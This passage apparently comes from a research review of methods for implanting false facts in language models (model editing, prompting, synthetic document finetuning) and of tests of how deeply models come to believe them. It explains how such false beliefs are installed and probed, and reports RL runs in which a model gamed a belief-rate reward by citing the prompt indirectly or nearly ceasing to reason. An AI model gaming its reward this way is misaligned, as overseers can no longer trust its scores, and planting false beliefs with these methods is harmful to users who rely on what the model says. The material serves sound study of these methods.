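The pruning results are good evidence that ROME and MEMIT edits don't erase the old answer. They don't show that the edited model favors the old answer over the target, because the old answer came back only after Holmov and colleagues deleted part of the model. The intact model could still favor the target in every situation that matters to a user.

One editor shows this very clearly. Cao and colleagues used their analysis to build MEGA, which changes the model's internal states as it runs and leaves all the weights as they were. The old answer must therefore still be there in full. They tested 120 CounterFact edits with two kinds of prompt that cast doubt on the new fact. The scores are the share of edits that held, from 0 to 1:

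| Model | Editor | Original prompt | First kind of doubt | Second kind of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| GPT2-XL | MEGA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEGA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

MEGA, which leaves the old answer untouched in the weights, holds up far better than the editor that changes the weights. MEGA depends on a detector to decide whether a prompt concerns the edited fact, so its edits might fail on prompts the detector misses. Still, whether the old answer survives is a separate question from how firmly the model prefers the new one.

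Following a passage isn't necessarily a failure either. People often give a model documents because they want it to use them instead of its memory, such as when a fact has changed since training. When the passage supported the target, the unedited model's rate of choosing the target rose from 33.7 to 88.5 percent, and few users would object to that. The same tendency makes the model choose "Aubert" when the passage supports Aubert. To find out whether edited facts are unusually easy to override, a tester would need facts that the unedited model already answers correctly, each paired with an equally convincing passage for a wrong answer. If those passages also lowered the rate of correct choices to about 6 percent, AlphaEdit's result would not be evidence of a weakness specific to editing.

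Whether the old answer survives matters most to someone who needs it erased, as with a home address, but some tests are more relevant to that need than others. A passage that contains the address reveals nothing new, because whoever wrote it already had the address. A mask that works on facts it wasn't trained on is more worrying. But Holmov and colleagues needed the unedited model to train their mask, and anyone who has that model can ask it for the address.

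Finding the old answer in the weights does little to help a safety researcher who has implanted a false fact, because it doesn't show how the model will treat the new answer. Another approach, used by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, is to test whether the model represents the implanted fact internally in the same way as its ordinary knowledge.

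## Broader tests of belief and a method that does better on them

Researchers mostly test an edit with questions about the edited fact itself. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard by requiring an implanted fact to behave like one the model learned in ordinary training. They call the degree to which it does so "belief depth" and measure it by checking whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged and represents it internally like its other knowledge. "Belief" is shorthand for this pattern and leaves open whether language models have beliefs in the human sense.

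### Twenty-four facts, from plausible to absurd

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model almost nine times as large as the Llama model in the multiple-choice tests. They sorted the facts into four grades by how strongly each one conflicts with what the model already knows:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
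| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

The knowledge cutoff is the date when the model's training text ends. In reality, Kansas voters rejected the amendment and the Syrian government fell. The appendix also lists the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota legislators as a false fact, although they happened. This is probably a mistake, because the event is not supposed to have happened in the false versions.

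Each fact is written as a story of several paragraphs. The Kansas story gives a margin of 52 to 48 percent, explains the turnout and describes the abortion ban that followed. The detail makes the claim more believable and answers questions that the claim alone would leave open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed a cube law.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting the stories. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts designed to convince the model, and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each story into single-sentence claims and edited those into the model.

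The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treat the story as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, and generating them cost about 80 dollars per story. The researchers then trained Llama on them as ordinary training text. They also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, because without these steps Llama tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

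### Using the fact in other tasks

One of the egregious false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used this fact, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions. The false fact should affect it because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet then judged whether each answer fitted the false story or the true one.

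Models given the facts by prompting or synthetic documents used them at a high rate in all three kinds of task, except for the egregious facts. Models edited with AlphaEdit largely failed to use the facts. The paper presents most of these rates in charts and gives few percentages in its text.

The rates also need careful reading because the judge could call an answer ambiguous, and the researchers left those answers out. The score is therefore

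$$\frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{false}} + n_{\text{true}}}$$

where $n_{\text{false}}$ and $n_{\text{true}}$ count the answers that fit each story. If 20 answers out of 100 fit the false story, 5 fit the true one and 75 are ambiguous, the score is 80 percent, although the model clearly used the false fact in only a fifth of its answers.

The judge's instructions also differ between tests. For questions about consequences, an answer that doesn't mention the false fact generally counts as fitting the true version, whereas for Fermi estimates, an answer that mentions neither version counts as ambiguous and is left out of the score. The same behaviour can therefore produce a higher score on Fermi estimates, so it is safer to compare methods within one test than to compare scores across tests.

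For events after the training cutoff, even the unedited model often favored the false story. Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions, in which nothing happened, seemed more likely. A high score on these facts is therefore weak evidence that training changed anything.

### Challenging the model

The researchers next tried to get the models to reject the implanted facts. In one test, they used the system prompt to warn the model that it had just been trained on something false and to tell it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they had the model look for errors in a text that contained the fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns.

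Models trained on synthetic documents kept most of the facts, except some of the egregious ones. Prompted models often dropped the facts, and AlphaEdit again did poorly. When asked about Kansas after the warning, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered that voters had defeated it.

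Longer reasoning hardly changed the model's belief in the implanted facts. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between accepting and rejecting a fact during its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. But this may only mean that current training doesn't teach models to question what they know.

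The debates were not always demanding. In the printed exchange about Kansas with the document-trained model, the opponent mostly objects that a result that narrow could not have had such immediate legal effects, and doesn't give the real result. When the researchers instead had a simulated web search return the full true story, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially.

That fall doesn't necessarily mean the edit was shallow. Slocum and colleagues also gave the unedited model search results supporting the false story, and for most kinds of fact this moved it about as far in the other direction. Models evidently follow a detailed, authoritative source whether it contradicts implanted or original knowledge. Gu and colleagues' experiment with passages didn't test the unedited model in this way.

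### Where synthetic documents fail

In the hardest test, the model saw the complete true and false stories side by side and reasoned about which was more likely to be right. Neither prompting nor synthetic documents did well on this test for the egregious facts. A model trained on the cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

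Edits tended to work better when the false fact was already plausible to the model before training. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false option in two-option questions. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation in success between facts.

Implausible facts also needed more varied training documents. One egregious example was a supposed convention among programmers of skipping any code marked "ignore below". Belief in it, measured with open questions, was 80 percent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 percent after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times. Repetition did not reduce belief in the more plausible facts.

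Models did not seem to discount documents that looked untrustworthy. The researchers began every document with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others.

### Truth probes

Slocum and colleagues looked inside the model with truth probes, simple classifiers that try to tell from an internal state $h$ whether the model has just read a true or a false statement. A probe of this kind computes

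$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The researchers trained theirs on 200 statements that put real things in the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company or a plant. They then took two-option questions about the implanted facts and attached each answer in turn. An implanted fact passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the original answer as false.

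Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on this test, except on the most egregious facts. But the prompted model abandons many of the same facts when challenged, so passing the probe isn't enough to show deep belief. The probe may detect which answer fits the context, and a prompted model's context includes a persuasive case for the false answer.

A stricter version of the test also trained the probe on implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true stories in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had left alone. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Including true stories made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents.

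This probe identified most of the false facts. It missed every event after the cutoff and three of the five before it, so in those cases the researchers found no single direction in the model's internal states that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. But if the test described the Minnesota attacks as they really happened, the probe correctly classified that story as true.

A probe's ability to detect a fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it either. The researchers found that the probe relied partly on how unsurprising a statement was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have picked up a quirk of their style. But it also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which is more suggestive of disbelief.

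### Why AlphaEdit does so much worse here

AlphaEdit had by far the highest target selection rate in Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, so its failure here suggests that a model can choose a new answer from a list without being able to use it elsewhere. However, nobody has run both kinds of test on the same AlphaEdit edits, and the two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

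The most important difference is probably the kind of facts installed. Gu and colleagues installed short answers that were mostly true, while Slocum and colleagues installed long false stories, which AlphaEdit was not designed to handle. AlphaEdit needs a subject, a relation and a target, and a story cut into such pieces loses much of what connects them. For example, "The amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent" is easy to edit but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state, year and topic identifies it, but the longer sentence makes AlphaEdit's key noisier, because the key is taken from the end of the subject and also reflects all the text before it.

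The researchers tried to keep each sentence short while including enough context to understand it. They also tried many differently worded edits for each claim, but this did not consistently improve the results. AlphaEdit often installed one aspect of a story but not a coherent whole.

Slocum and colleagues also describe AlphaEdit as changing one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas Gu and colleagues changed five layers of an 8-billion-parameter one. Synthetic documents worked equally well or better in larger models, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit at different sizes. Their result is therefore good evidence that AlphaEdit, adapted in this way, can't implant a complicated story, but much weaker evidence about a simple edit such as the one for 14 Irene. Someone could test that edit by asking the edited model which country the asteroid's discoverer was born in.

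Two other experiments in the paper show more directly that giving the right answer isn't enough. In one, the researchers trained models on 40,000 texts each time but changed how varied the texts were. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the story. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. The method, the model and the number of texts were the same, so the difference must come from the content of the texts.

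In the other experiment, the researchers told the unedited model to pretend that the false story was true. The model scored well on both open and two-option questions, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. A high target selection rate can therefore come from a model that is only pretending. This is less of a concern for AlphaEdit's result on ZsRE, where the prompts did not include an instruction to pretend.

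### Multiple-choice and written tests when an edit works

Earlier work at Anthropic shows how the two kinds of test compare when an editing method mostly succeeds. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents for each implanted fact. (This is a different Wang from the one behind WISE.) They used false events from after and before the knowledge cutoff and egregiously false claims, with four facts in each group, and gave the model four tests:

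| Test | What the model sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | a question and four options, including the implanted answer but not always the true one | picks an option |
| Two-way choice | a question with the implanted and the true answer | picks an option |
| Open question | only the question | writes an answer |
| Comparison of accounts | full descriptions of the false and the true version | reasons about which is more likely to be true |

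On the first three tests, training made the model in every group more likely to know the implanted answer, choose it over the true one and write it. Edits can therefore succeed on multiple-choice questions, although the results for RLEdit and UltraEdit might have suggested that the format always makes them fail.

Scores were lower when the model compared two accounts, and they fell steadily as the facts became less plausible. Haiku used the cube law in a physics problem but rejected it when shown both accounts. The difference between choosing and writing an answer doesn't explain the lower scores, because the comparison also requires a written answer. Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama 3.3 70B, where open and two-option questions gave similar results and the comparison was harder.

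When a model compares full accounts instead of answering a two-option question, it reads far more text, has to consider directly which version is true, and can reason before answering. Longer reasoning probably isn't the main reason the comparison weakens belief, because it made little difference in Slocum and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B, which included this comparison. The detailed true account is a more likely cause, since search results containing such an account also weakened belief.

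The simpler tests also have flaws. On the four-option questions, the unedited model scored above the 25 percent expected from guessing because the wording sometimes gave the answer away. On open questions about events, the unedited model declined to answer about half the time, and the trained model about a fifth of the time. Wang and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores, so the two models' scores cover different sets of answers.

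### When a judge mistakes compliance for belief

A judge can find that a model's answer agrees with a false fact even if the model has only followed its instructions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) faced this problem in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*. Instead of training a separate model for every implanted fact, they wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 false facts, with each document's fact in the tag before it, then tested the model on facts it had not seen.

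Their judge checks whether a response acts on the fact and whether the response or its reasoning cites the prompt as the source. If either includes a phrase like "the provided facts state that…", the model is following the prompt, so the answer doesn't count towards what they call the belief rate. After they trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on about 90 percent of new facts, but at most 20 percent of the time without citing the prompt. Without the second check, the training would have looked almost completely successful.

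The smaller model did much better. On simple questions, its belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. To reduce the remaining citations of the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that earn a reward. A response earned the reward if the judge found that it acted on the fact and never named the prompt as the fact's source.

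Several early attempts scored well without achieving the score's purpose. One version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model then acted on 95 percent of the facts, but it cited the prompt in 78 to 93 percent of its answers to direct questions. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate but almost stopped reasoning, so the judge had little chance of finding a citation.

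The final version did well on several tests it was not trained on, and on some it matched models trained on a single fact. But on questions that assumed the true fact, reinforcement learning made the model slightly less likely to stand by the false one. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that reinforcement learning may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believed the fact. If so, the belief rate has the same weakness as a teacher-forced score on the editing prompt, because training optimized it directly.

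### Looking for signs of disbelief

For a check that the reward did not target, Sutradhar and Roger read the model's internal states with a Jacobian lens. This works like the logit lens but first applies a matrix $J_\ell$, which approximates how a change to the state at layer $\ell$ affects the final state:

$$\text{token scores} = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix $W_U$. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. If a model repeats a fact while registering it as false, such words should show up. These are the average counts in layers 16 to 28, taken at the end of the tag, before the model starts its answer:

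| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | true | 0.007 |
| Unedited | false | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | that fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | a different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | true | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | false | 0.013 |

The model trained to believe the tag shows almost no sign of registering a new false fact as false. The result was the same when a new lens was fitted to each trained model, to check whether training had changed the internal states in a way that made the original lens inaccurate.

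Still, the absence of these words doesn't prove belief. Sutradhar and Roger also put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, and the count was 1.74 for the unedited model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Training had lowered the count even for statements the models had no special reason to accept, so some of the low count inside the tag may reflect a general loss of scepticism towards the system prompt.

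The lens also poorly predicted which false facts the model would keep asserting when challenged. Before reinforcement learning, the model maintained a false fact through two rounds of objections in 47 percent of conversations, and the lens's falsity readings were almost unrelated to which facts the model maintained (a rank correlation of 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the model maintained the false fact in 55 percent of conversations, and the correlation was −0.37, so it was somewhat more likely to abandon facts with higher falsity readings. The unedited model maintained the false fact in fewer than 1 percent.

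Training on synthetic documents can also make a model more credulous about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether named things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The unedited Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8 percent of being real. In 25 models that had each learned one false fact from 10,000 documents, the average was 34 percent, while confidence in real things hardly changed. A test of only the implanted fact can't detect this. Testers could also mistake some of that general credulity for belief in the fact itself, unless they include unrelated false claims that the model should still reject.
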